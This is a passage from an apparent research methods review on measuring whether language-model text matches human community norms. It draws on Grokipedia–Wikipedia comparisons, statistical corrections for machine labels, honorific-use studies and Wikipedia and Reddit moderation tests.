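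Leaving out the copied articles creates another problem, because xAI did not choose at random which articles to rewrite. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found that Grok was more likely to have rewritten pages with many references and recent editor disputes. Of the articles on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93% lacked the notice, compared with 44% of all articles. The rewritten articles therefore overrepresent the subjects on which Musk had complained about Wikipedia. Even so, Hadad and colleagues found that the two encyclopedias gave largely the same accounts of who did what to whom, though the emphasis differed on some topics.

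#### Politicians

Researchers have looked hardest for political differences. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), four models rated 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in their favour. The models rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles as biased for or against the person. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, and Wikipedia to those from parties that support equality for LGBT people. Grok, one of the four models, also rated Grokipedia as less neutral, though only slightly.

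The judges' standards differed widely. Claude classified 25% of the articles as neutral and DeepSeek 87%, and no human raters checked either model's ratings. But all four judges found more bias in Grokipedia, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a classifier instead. For each sentence, it estimates the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's lean is the average of the first minus the average of the second. Koch and Posztos compared the lean with a standard left–right score that political scientists calculate from votes in Congress, which was available for 1,022 politicians. Each unit to the right on that score raised the lean by 0.210 on Wikipedia and 0.437 on Grokipedia. The gap between a politician's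 two biographies was roughly

Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × left–right score

Negative scores are liberal, and the gap between Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies is zero for politicians who score about −0.30. Grokipedia's biographies lean further right than Wikipedia's for politicians above that point, who include moderate Democrats, and further left for those below it. This is why nine in ten Republican biographies moved to the right while the average Democratic one did not move. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than simply favouring one party, though by their own formula its biography of a politician in the exact centre would also lean further right than Wikipedia's.

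They acknowledge that the classifier can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions. It would rate an article as more conservative if more of the sentences described a senator's opposition to abortion, even if every sentence were neutral. The result held among the pairs closest in length, so length alone doesn't explain it. But the steeper slope could still come from a difference in what the articles cover, and human readers would have to mark individual sentences to find out.

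#### Citations

Encyclopedias also follow norms about what to cite and how often. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles in September 2026, chosen from Wikipedia's most heavily edited pages. Wikipedia articles averaged 34.0 citations per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 16.0, while Grokipedia articles averaged 21.8, with a standard deviation of 5.5. Academic works made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's.

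Triedman and Mantzarlis had seemed to find the opposite. Among the 100 websites that each encyclopedia cited most, 19 of Grokipedia's were academic and only two of Wikipedia's. The two studies used samples from different dates, and they also classified different things. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the cited work, whereas Triedman and Mantzarlis classified the website. Wikipedia's editors often cite a scholarly book through a link to Google Books or the Internet Archive, which counts as academic under the first method but not the second.

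Mehdizadeh and colleagues point out that Grokipedia's steady rate of citation could come from a fixed quota, though they can't tell whether one exists. If xAI told Grok to cite a source every 50 words or so, the steady rate wouldn't be evidence of what Grok had learned from other people's writing.

#### What xAI's instructions hide

xAI has not published the instructions that Grok follows or explained how it finds its sources. A difference from Wikipedia might come from Grok's pretraining, its post-training, its instructions or the web pages it looked up. Given Musk's stated aims, instructions are an obvious candidate for the political differences, but Vlahos and colleagues could not separate them from the effects of training data. A match with Wikipedia may likewise be copying. The pair is therefore useful for finding out what readers of Grokipedia get, and poor evidence about implicit norms.

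Grokipedia's articles also change in ways that have little to do with norms. Those that Vlahos and colleagues studied averaged about 15,500 words in the first version and 6,500 in the second. The date of a scrape also doesn't show how old the text is. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) reported in August that updates had stopped four months earlier.

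An encyclopedia would be more informative if its instructions were public and the model writing it had no access to other texts. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, built one this way by having GPT-5-mini and two open models write about 1.3 million articles from memory, and released every prompt. They measured how much the articles' vocabulary overlapped with Wikipedia's, giving more weight to rare words. On heavily edited subjects the score was 0.256, compared with 0.46 to 0.49 for Grokipedia in an earlier study. The lower score suggests much less copying, although some overlap is unavoidable when two articles have the same subject, and a model can also reproduce Wikipedia from memory.

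For some topics, Saeed and Razniewski told the models to write from a neutral, left-leaning or conservative point of view. This lets researchers measure how much an instruction changes the text, which outsiders can't do for Grokipedia. They mainly studied facts (on subjects Wikipedia covers, it supported 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims and contradicted 1.2%), but the same method could be used to study norms such as honorifics.

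### The four designs side by side

| Design | Held equal | Measured | Main result | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a Wikipedia sentence | The first six to nine words | Sentiment, toxicity, regard and gendered words | GPT-2 was more negative overall, but gaps between groups grew in some cases and shrank in others | Genre, memorised sentences, and facts that only the editors knew |
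| Writing rules for a film plot | The plot and the form of the rule | Ratings of accuracy, cultural specificity and stereotyping | GPT-4o's rules were about as accurate as people's but more generic | Pictures and instructions that encouraged people to be specific |
| Rewriting a paper for another field | The target field, but not the paper | Jargon, length, readability, use of evidence and order of topics | Models adapted some vocabulary and otherwise made the same changes for every field | General rewriting habits, and words tied to the paper's subject |
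| Comparing Grokipedia with Wikipedia | The subject of the article | Similarity, political lean and citations | Much of the text was close to Wikipedia's, with differences in politics and sources | Copying, xAI's instructions, and the choice of which articles to rewrite |

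## Calculating the difference and ruling out false ones

Comparing models with people often means comparing two percentages, such as how often each uses a respectful verb. A gap between them is evidence of different norms only if it is too large to be chance and nothing else about the two sets of texts explains it. The calculations below use figures from the honorifics study where possible and invented ones elsewhere. They illustrate the method and are not new findings about the models.

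### The difference in rates

Suppose a form appears in a share p_M of n_M model texts and a share p_H of n_H human texts. The difference, with its 95% confidence interval, is

(p_M − p_H) ± 1.96 √[p_M(1 − p_M)/n_M + p_H(1 − p_H)/n_H]

Mukherjee and colleagues found respectful forms in 61.2% of the texts GPT-4o wrote directly in Hindi about named people, compared with 77.9% of 10,731 Wikipedia articles, a difference of −16.7 percentage points. The paper gives both 1,000 and 10,000 as the number of people the model wrote about. The margin of error is ±3.1 points with the first number and ±1.2 with the second, so chance is not a plausible explanation in either case.

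The formula assumes that the texts are independent. But biographies by one editor tend to use the same forms, as do several answers to one prompt, so the real margin is wider. A cluster bootstrap allows for this by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of 82 scientific papers, draws 82 papers at random with replacement, keeps all the comparisons for each, recalculates the result and repeats this 10,000 times. A study of biographies could resample editors for the human texts and prompts for the model texts.

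### The same mix of people

A rate also depends on whom the texts describe. The ratios that Mukherjee and colleagues published imply that Hindi Wikipedia uses respectful forms for 81.9% of men and 67.9% of women, and that only 27.4% of its subjects are women. A model that used respectful forms at the same rates for each sex, but wrote about equal numbers of men and women, would have an overall rate of 74.9%. It would appear 3.0 points less respectful than Wikipedia even though it follows the same norm.

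Reweighting removes this false difference. The researcher chooses one set of weights w_g for the groups g and applies it to both sources:

reweighted rate = Σ_g w_g p_g

Here p_g is the rate within group g. If each sex is given a weight of one half, Wikipedia's rate also becomes 74.9% and the gap disappears.

Reweighting gives small groups more influence. The Hindi sample has only 66 subjects under 18. If the new weights made children a quarter of the total, and 60% of them received respectful forms, those 66 articles alone would give Wikipedia's reweighted rate a margin of error of about ±3 points, compared with ±0.8 for the original rate.

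If the model writes about the same people as the corpus, researchers can compare the texts in pairs. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, 60 receive the respectful form only from the model and 100 only from Wikipedia. The model's rate is then 4.0 percentage points lower than Wikipedia's, with a margin of ±2.5. Treating the two sets as unrelated would widen the margin to about ±3.6. However, because these are real people, the model may have memorised their articles.

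### One regression for both sources

Two sources can have the same overall rate but different gaps between groups. Checking for this requires estimating the difference between the sources' coefficients, not just running a separate regression on each and seeing which coefficients are significant. Suppose that the coefficient for women is −0.30 ± 0.10 on Wikipedia and −0.20 ± 0.28 in a model's output. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 0.10 ± 0.30, which is no evidence that the model's gender gap differs from Wikipedia's.

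A single regression on all the texts tests the difference directly:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁M + b₂W + b₃MW

M is 1 for a model's text and 0 for a human one, and W is 1 if the subject is a woman. The gender gap is b₂ in the human texts and b₂ + b₃ in the model's, so the interaction coefficient b₃ is the difference between the two gaps.

The published coefficients give a rough estimate of b₃ for GPT-4o. On Hindi Wikipedia they are 0.45 for men and −0.34 for women, a gap (women minus men) of −0.79. For GPT-4o writing about named people they are −0.31 and −0.07, a gap of +0.24. The difference between the two gaps puts b₃ at about 1.03. If GPT-4o wrote about 500 men and 500 women, the margin of error would be roughly ±0.3, so sampling error would not explain the difference. Other things equal, women's odds of a respectful form were less than half of men's on Wikipedia but about 1.3 times men's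 in GPT-4o's text.

The regression should also include the other traits, such as age and fame, and their interactions with M. Otherwise, a difference in how the sources treat young people could be mistaken for a difference in how they treat women. But testing every interaction for eight traits, six models, four tasks and two languages takes 384 tests, and about 19 of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. To limit these false positives, researchers can choose a few interactions in advance or set a stricter threshold.

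### Sampling settings that exaggerate a preference

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before the software picks a word. If the model gives one of two forms a probability of p, then at temperature T it produces that form with probability

p_T = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5, a form with a probability of 78% appears about 93% of the time.

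A majority vote has almost the same effect. If a researcher collects five texts for each subject and records only the more common form, the chance of recording the respectful one is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.78, this is also about 93%. Both procedures push rates away from 50%, so they exaggerate differences between groups:

| | Elders | Children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 78% | 40% | 38 points |
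| Temperature 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 62 points |
| Majority of five | 93% | 32% | 61 points |

With both at once, the elders' rate would be 99.6%.

Mukherjee and colleagues called each model five times for each subject and used the majority label, which could affect one of their comparisons. In Bengali, GPT-4o used respectful forms for 89.1% of invented people, slightly above Wikipedia's 86.6%. But if GPT-4o had the same probability of using them for every subject, a probability of only about 74.5% would produce 89.1% after the majority vote. GPT-4o would then be *less* inclined than Wikipedia's editors to use respectful forms, because Wikipedia's figure counts each article once, without a vote.

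That is one extreme. At the other, a model that always honours the same 78% of subjects and never honours the rest would score 78% with or without a vote. Real models probably fall between the two, and the five separate labels for each subject would show where.

To avoid the distortion, researchers can sample at temperature 1, turn off settings that discard unlikely words, and average the five labels. They can also read the model's probabilities directly where the form appears, if those are available. Researchers who want to know what users see should keep the product's normal settings, but the result will reflect those settings as well as what the model learned.

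### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Precision is the share of texts labelled respectful that really are, and recall is the share of respectful texts that the labeller finds. Multiplying the labelled rate by precision gives the share of all texts that the labeller correctly marked as respectful. Dividing by recall then adds back those it missed:

true rate = labelled rate × precision / recall

For each language, two native speakers checked GPT-4o's labels on 100 Wikipedia articles. Measured against the first Bengali annotator's labels, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.85. Correcting the Bengali Wikipedia rate for these errors gives 86.6% × 0.97 / 0.85, or about 99%. With the second annotator, the precision was 0.99 and the corrected rate is 101%, which is impossible. In Hindi, the correction gives about 80% with either annotator.

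The published scores imply that GPT-4o marked 78 of the 100 Bengali articles as respectful, while the annotators marked 89 and 91. But GPT-4o marked 86.6% of the full corpus as respectful, and a random sample of 100 would contain 78 or fewer such articles only 1–2% of the time. The checked articles were therefore either an unusual random sample or not a representative one. In Hindi, GPT-4o marked 79 articles as respectful, which fits its corpus rate of 77.9%, and the annotators marked 81 and 82.

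Statisticians have several other ways to combine many machine labels with a few human ones. An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, uses the same formula that estimates the true share of machine-written Wikipedia articles from the share flagged. For honorifics, the detection rate is the labeller's sensitivity, or recall. The false positive rate is 1 minus the labeller's specificity, the share of plain texts it correctly marks as plain.

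Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead subtracts the labeller's average error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as

true rate = labelled rate in the corpus − (labelled rate − human rate in the checked sample)

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adjusts it for any difference between the corpus and the checked sample:

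true rate = human rate + λ(labelled rate in the corpus − labelled rate in the checked sample)

The researcher picks the value of λ that makes the estimate most precise. A poor labeller gets a λ close to 0, so its labels hardly affect the result. The next table shows the results of applying each method to the counts implied by the published scores, with one estimate for each annotator.

| Method | Bengali | Hindi |
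|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87% | 78% |
| Precision and recall | 99%, 101% | 80%, 80% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 102%, 103% | 80%, 81% |
| PPI | 98%, 100% | 80%, 81% |
| PPI++ | 92%, 94% | 80%, 81% |
| Human labels alone | 89%, 91% | 81%, 82% |

All the methods agree in Hindi, but in Bengali the corrected estimates run from 92% to 103%, so 100 checked articles are too few to determine the rate. The estimate of specificity is especially weak because it depends on only the 11 articles that the first annotator considered plain, or the second annotator's 9. Plain PPI has a margin of about ±7 points, wider than the ±6 from counting the human labels alone. With 1,000 checked articles, PPI's margin would be about ±2.3 points if the error rates stayed the same.

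### Choosing a correction and a sample to check

The best correction depends on how the checked texts were chosen. Chen and colleagues prove that if they are a random sample of the corpus, PPI is more precise in large samples than the older sensitivity and specificity correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that PPI becomes biased if the proportion of respectful texts in the checked sample differs from that in the corpus. The older correction remains valid in that case, as long as the labeller recognises each form equally well in both sets.

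That condition can fail when the two sets have different authors. Suppose Wikipedia and a model both use respectful forms 80% of the time. On Wikipedia, the labeller has a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.84, so the measured rate is 78.4%. On the model's text, the labeller has the same specificity but a sensitivity of only 0.85, so the measured rate is 71.2%, a false gap of 7.2 points. Correcting both rates with the error rates measured on Wikipedia widens the gap to 9.2 points.

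Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. Two models answered biology questions, and a third model graded the answers. The first model was actually 4.8 points more accurate than the second, but a correction that assumed the same grading errors for both put it 33 points behind (confidence interval 19 to 49). Checking the grader separately on each model's answers and using PPI++ correctly put the first model ahead, but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the labeller's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each source, with confidence intervals. A value near 0 means the labeller is hardly better than guessing, and a clear difference between sources means they cannot share a correction.

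In the honorifics study, the reported human check covers only Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o's error rates could be higher or lower on the models' paragraphs, and the comparison between models and editors depends on its error rates for both kinds of text.

How many texts people need to check depends on the labeller and the precision required. In one example from Lee and colleagues, getting a confidence interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 checked cases when the labeller has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5–10% of a corpus, which would mean 500 to 1,000 articles in each language here.

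Researchers can also spend their checks more efficiently:

- *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) collects more human labels from the groups of annotators whose answers the model predicts worst, then weights the labels to undo the uneven sampling. A study of honorifics could do the same with groups of subjects and check more biographies of children.
- *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses the machine labels to decide which texts people should check. Its intervals remain valid even if the researcher keeps looking at the results and stops once they are precise enough.
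- *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) keeps the labeller's probability for each category, since a text labelled "respectful" with 55% confidence carries less information than one labelled with 99%. It finds that this choice can affect how precise a corrected regression is.

Regressions need their own correction. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation* explains that small random errors mostly shrink coefficients. For example, if the labeller has the Hindi error rates for both men and women, the true gap of 14 points between them would appear as about 11. Random errors can therefore make groups look too alike, as a low compression ratio does for societies. Errors related to a trait are more dangerous. A labeller that misses respectful forms more often in articles about women would create a gender gap that isn't in the articles. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*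 (2026) lists software for the correction, including the Python package ppi_py, which adjusts both regression coefficients and their confidence intervals.

These corrections can make real effects harder to detect. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Regression corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone produced false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and machine labels.

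Newer labelling models are more accurate, but Baumann and colleagues found that accuracy explained much less of the risk of a wrong conclusion than the task did. Errors were most common for results close to the threshold of significance, where nearly 70% of conclusions could be wrong. A researcher could have produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect by picking a convenient model and prompt wording. Choosing the model and prompt before seeing any results, and reporting every version tried, makes such false results harder to produce.

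### Models as labellers of their own text

GPT-4o labelled both the Wikipedia articles and the output of six models, including its own, which could make the comparison circular. Mukherjee and colleagues reply that writing and labelling are separate tasks. GPT-4o has to choose a form when it writes, but to label a text it only has to identify the form used, not judge whether it is appropriate. It could use a plain verb for a revered poet and still correctly label that verb as plain.

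Nobody asked GPT-4o to mark its own choices as correct, so the reply addresses the worry that it might do so. It doesn't rule out mistakes that GPT-4o makes in both writing and reading. For example, if GPT-4o tends to mix a respectful pronoun with a plain verb, it may also tend to overlook the plain verb when it reads the paragraph.

The labelling prompt adds to the risk. GPT-4o received the article and had to give, in one answer, the subject's age, sex and fame, the form used in the article, and the form it would use itself in writing and in conversation. Its own preference could influence how it labelled the article, especially in mixed or unclear cases. Asking about the article's verbs in a separate prompt, with the subject's name hidden, would be safer.

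The instructions may also explain some of the missed respectful forms in Bengali. Some respectful and plain pronouns differ only by a nasal mark, and the guidelines for the human annotators warned that people use the two spellings interchangeably. But the published prompt for GPT-4o listed one of the unmarked spellings, *tara*, as plain. Someone following the prompt literally would label as plain some articles that a native speaker would consider respectful.

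Percentage agreement overstates how well GPT-4o labelled the articles. It agreed with the Bengali annotators on 85% of them, but labels assigned at random in the same proportions would agree on about 72%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47 between GPT-4o and the annotators in Bengali and 0.78 in Hindi. The human annotators reached 0.89 and 0.97 with each other. GPT-3.5 reached only 0.13 and 0.19, so agreement depended heavily on which model did the labelling.

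*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that use models to evaluate text in several languages or in languages with little training data. It finds that researchers tend to trust the models too much, that most studies rely on a single model, and that models tend to favour their own output. The evidence of favouritism comes from judgments of quality, which leave more room for it than identifying a verb ending does. Still, adding a second labelling model from another developer is an easy way to find doubtful cases. It can't replace the human check, because different models often make the same mistakes.

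A rule-based program makes different mistakes from a language model, so combining the two can help. The Korean check of sentence endings raised agreement with people from 0.69 to 0.94, averaged across eight labelling models. Jeong and colleagues used the program only to reject responses in which a sentence ending clearly didn't fit the required speech level, and a model judged the rest. The program couldn't have judged every response by itself because some endings occur at more than one level.

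The Korean improvement may be larger than researchers should expect elsewhere, for two reasons. Jeong and colleagues noticed the models' confusion while comparing them with human labels, and then appear to have measured the improvement on the same labels. Their program also had the level each response was supposed to use, while a Wikipedia article has no required form. In Bengali, a program could instead look for endings such as those in *lekhen* and *lekhe*, and send an article to a person when the endings conflict with the model's label.

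### Texts of different kinds

Different kinds of text aren't comparable, even if every label is correct. For Wikipedia, GPT-4o labelled the opening paragraph of an article. The models writing directly in Hindi or Bengali were asked for a "detailed and vivid paragraph" about the person's notable actions, legacy and impact on society. That wording encourages a tribute, and people might also use more respectful forms in a tribute than in an encyclopedia. In the version without a name, the models were asked for an imaginary story about a made-up character, so the comparison was between fiction and an encyclopedia.

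Researchers who build datasets for detecting machine-written text have a similar problem, because a detector may learn to recognise differences in length or topic instead of authorship. *TEXTMACHINA* (Sarvazyan, González and Franco-Salvador, 2024) describes a tool that removes many of these differences. A study of norms can use several of its methods.

| What to match | How a mismatch can mislead | How to match it |
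|---|---|---|
| Length | A longer text has more verbs and more chances to include a respectful one | Base the model's length limit on the human texts, then shorten both sets to similar lengths |
| Topic | Achievements may attract more respectful forms than a list of dates | Give the model the facts that the human text covers |
| Opening | An opening that already contains a respectful form prompts the model to continue with it | Start the model from the human text's first words, and leave those words out of both counts |
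| Register | Tributes, stories and encyclopedias may follow different norms | Ask for an encyclopedia introduction, or find human texts in the style that the model used |

Text length matters most if a single respectful verb is enough for a text to count as respectful. If each verb independently had a 30% chance of being respectful, 51% of texts with two verbs would count, compared with 94% of texts with eight. The real effect would be smaller because writers usually keep to one form throughout a text. Calculating the share of respectful verbs in each text avoids this effect of length.

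Openings are easy to match in Hindi because the verb usually comes at the end of the sentence. A prompt can include the person's name, date of birth and nationality and still leave the model to generate the verb form.

Matching register is harder, because prompting the model for "a Wikipedia introduction" makes the texts more alike but also specifies whose style to imitate. The result then shows whether the model can reproduce the editors' norm, not whether it follows that norm by default.

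Researchers can measure the effect of genre by having both people and the model write both kinds of text. Suppose both use respectful forms in 78% of encyclopedia introductions and 88% of vivid paragraphs. Comparing the model's vivid paragraphs with people's introductions would make the model appear to use respectful forms 10 points more often, when the whole difference comes from genre. Calibrated distance similarly subtracts the ordinary distance between two Wikipedia editions. The regression can include genre and its interaction with source to show whether the model adjusts to the kind of text as much as people do.

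## Whether model output can stand in for what a community does

If a model and a reference corpus still agree after every correction for chance, mislabelling and genre, a researcher might treat the model's biographies as evidence of how Hindi speakers show respect, because prompting a model is far cheaper than interviewing speakers. That inference assumes that the model's output reflects its training text, that the training text reflects how the community writes, and that the community's writing reflects its practice.

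### From output to practice

| Step | How it can fail in the Hindi case | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| From output to training text | Post-training or the wording of the prompt changes how often the model writes *hain* | Vary the task, compare the assistant with its base model, and count the forms in the training text if it is public |
| From training text to the community's writing | Much of the Hindi comes from translation software, newspapers with style rules or a few prolific editors | Find out who wrote the text, and compare it with writing by known members of the community |
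| From writing to practice | People speak less formally than they write, or other editors change their wording | Ask members, observe them, or study records of what they accept and reject |

The honorifics study tests parts of this chain of inference. How often the models used respectful forms depended heavily on the task, which weakens the inference from their output to their training text. Native speakers preferred these forms about as often as Wikipedia editors used them. This supports using Wikipedia as a guide to what Hindi speakers like to read, but it doesn't show how they talk about people they know.

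Even if every step is sound, the whole chain can be weak. Suppose a researcher measures how often many kinds of people, such as elders, children and film stars, receive respectful forms in the model's output, in its training text, in the community's writing and in daily life. Each set of rates correlates with the next at r = 0.9. If the mismatches at the three steps are unrelated, output correlates with daily life at 0.9³, or 0.73. But if they reinforce one another, the correlation can be as low as

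4r³ − 3r = 0.22

Mismatches can reinforce one another. For example, reporting bias can distort the training text, and software that always picks the most probable word can then exaggerate the distortion.

Researchers who have data on what a community does can skip the three steps and compare the model's output with that data directly, as Eriksson and colleagues did with their survey of 90 societies. The steps matter where no such data exist, which is also where model output would be most useful as a substitute for the community.

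### A written norm: Wikipedia's neutrality policy

Wikipedia's editors leave a public record of how they apply their neutrality policy, so researchers can check a model's judgments against the community's decisions. According to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), 126 language editions have a formal policy on neutral point of view.

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2024) used pairs of passages from English Wikipedia. Each pair consisted of a passage that an editor had considered biased and the editor's neutral replacement. In the first task, a model had to classify a single passage as biased or neutral. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium with six prompts each. The prompts contained a minimal definition of neutrality, Wikipedia's policy, or the policy plus a description of the kinds of biased wording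 in the data, each with or without ten labelled examples.

The models were right 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and no combination of model and prompt scored above 64%. Giving the models the policy made no significant difference, but the study could have missed a small benefit because it tested each combination on only 300 passages, which leaves a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Without examples, GPT-4 scored 59% with the minimal definition and 63% with the policy.

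The models also differ in how readily they label a passage biased. GPT-3.5 labelled 83% of passages biased when it had no examples, while Mistral-Medium erred towards labelling them neutral. Newer models still differ in this way. When Vlahos and colleagues gave four of them the same definition of neutrality, the models' agreement about Wikipedia's articles on politicians was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

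The models seemed to rely on emotive words. For example, they marked one passage as biased although it only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

These scores are poor for models that have almost certainly trained on Wikipedia. One possible reason is that a finished article contains the wording editors kept, but not the wording they rejected or their reasons for rejecting it. But the task is also hard for people. Each label comes from one editor's decision, and the models saw the passage without the rest of the article. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't compare the models with a panel of editors, so nobody knows how often a second editor would have agreed with the first. The test also covered only wording, while the policy requires articles to give each viewpoint space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. A single passage can't show whether an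 article does that.

### Rewrites that the public preferred

In the second task, GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased passages in four ways each. It removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but those made up only 37% of all the words it removed. Editors changed 3.8 words per passage on average and GPT-4 changed 13.9, not counting common words such as "the". Editors mostly deleted words, whereas GPT-4 added more than it deleted. With the simpler of the two rewriting methods, telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary raised the 37% share to 47%, but it then removed 67% of the words editors had removed instead of 77%.

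For example, an editor objected only to the word "unfortunately" in a sentence about a language that few people on Java still use. GPT-4 dropped the word too, but in one rewrite it also attributed the decline to "changes in linguistic preferences".

The researchers then showed rewrites by editors and by GPT-4 to 147 American crowdworkers without saying who wrote which. The crowdworkers judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time. The preference for GPT-4 remained in a small follow-up that let people call the two versions equally neutral, which they did in 21% of cases.

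The crowdworkers' ratings favored GPT-4 over Wikipedia's editors, but they don't show that GPT-4 follows Wikipedia's norm better. The crowdworkers were judging as readers, and they may have rewarded the grammar and style changes that GPT-4 also made. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback contributed to the ratings, since it teaches models to write what people in general like. The public can therefore like text that departs from what a community does.

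A model can differ from the editors without being wrong. One passage stated that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to the more confident "treats", while one of GPT-4's versions had "claims to treat". The researchers thought GPT-4 had arguably applied the policy more faithfully. If so, its rewrite is better evidence than the editor's of what the policy requires, though it is less useful for learning how editors behave.

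### Newer tests on Reddit

More recent models have similar trouble with Reddit, a site of thousands of forums called subreddits. Members vote comments up or down, and volunteer moderators remove those that break the forum's rules.

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half with scores in the top 5% for their subreddit and half from the bottom 70%. The researchers measured how well models told the two groups apart using AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one. Guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4o reached 0.62 when the prompt included a description of the subreddit and the comment being answered. GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons before answering, scored between 0.53 and 0.57. ModernBERT, a far smaller model that the researchers trained on the subreddits' own votes, scored 0.74.

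That comparison favours ModernBERT because it gave probabilities, while the prompted models could only answer yes or no. A small version of Google's Gemma is a fairer comparison because it also gave one-word answers. After training on the votes, it scored 0.71 with the same context as GPT-4o.

Goyal and colleagues also report that models with a basic prompt missed over 80% of the comments that communities valued. The prompt probably contributed to this, because it asked whether a comment was in the top 5% when half of the test comments were. A model that applied the 5% figure literally would rarely output "yes".

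It is also unclear how much the prompted models lacked knowledge of each community, as opposed to knowledge of Reddit voters in general. ModernBERT scored 0.73 when trained on all 15 subreddits together, almost as high as when trained on each separately. But the combined training set was 15 times as large, which could have made up for the loss of local detail.

Votes show what members like, but what a community forbids is harder to find in ordinary web text because moderators have removed it. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) instead uses moderation logs that 24 subreddits made public, covering 4.3 million decisions from before ChatGPT's release. About one in seven of these decisions was part of a case in which two moderators took opposite actions.

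Many of these cases had little to do with norms. In one, an automatic filter removed a comment for containing the joke word "europoor", and a person restored it. The paper gives conflicting figures for disputes that involved only people: 54% of disputed actions in one count and at most 8% of disputed cases in another. Disagreement between people could therefore account for between about 1% and 7% of the log.

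The researchers gave six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash, a subreddit's description and rules and asked them to approve or remove comments. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, scored 0.61 when human moderators had not disagreed and 0.51 when they had, on a measure where guessing scores about 0.5. The models saw only the comment, while moderators can read the conversation around it and look up the user's history. Almost 40% of the comments in the log were there because moderators had put a whole discussion under review, a decision that the wording of a single comment can't explain.

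*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) compared models on 97 subreddits. Models did better when given the subreddit a comment came from, but adding the official rules to the subreddit's name did not improve ChatGPT's performance. The study found that moderators' actual criteria often can't be inferred from the official rules.

Stating a custom worked far better in the tests by Arif and colleagues, probably because a custom, such as opening presents after the party, specifies what to do. With a rule against judgmental language, someone still has to decide which words are judgmental. Communities make those decisions case by case, and the written rule doesn't contain them.

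### What Wikipedia's editors notice

Editors can explain what is wrong with a text in ways that word counts can't. For *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 editors who had used language models in their editing, from newcomers to someone with more than 159,000 edits. The editors most often complained that models broke Wikipedia's three core content policies. The text was promotional, with phrases such as "one of the best", which breaks the neutrality policy. Its sources were unreliable or invented, which breaks the requirement that readers be able to verify every claim. It contained made-up facts, which breaks the ban on original research. One editor also noticed English expressions that Wikipedia's articles don't normally use. Avoiding those expressions is closer to an implicit norm.

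Correcting these problems takes knowledge that experienced editors find hard to put into words. One editor with 20 years of practice described knowing "in my gut" what belongs in Wikipedia. A newcomer reread a model's draft several times but could not tell what to cut until another editor pointed it out.

Other editors quickly spotted and rejected newcomers' model-written text but usually let experienced editors' contributions pass without comment. One experienced editor was praised for copyediting that ChatGPT had done. Model-assisted text that survives on Wikipedia has therefore often been handled by an experienced editor, and the model alone should not get credit for following the norms.

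One interviewee had seen editors attack an article for being AI-generated, and thought that they sometimes attacked good edits for the same reason. This suggests a norm about who writes the text, and English Wikipedia has since made it explicit by banning most model-written content. Comparing wording could not reveal this norm, because a sentence that is acceptable from a person can be unacceptable when a model writes it.

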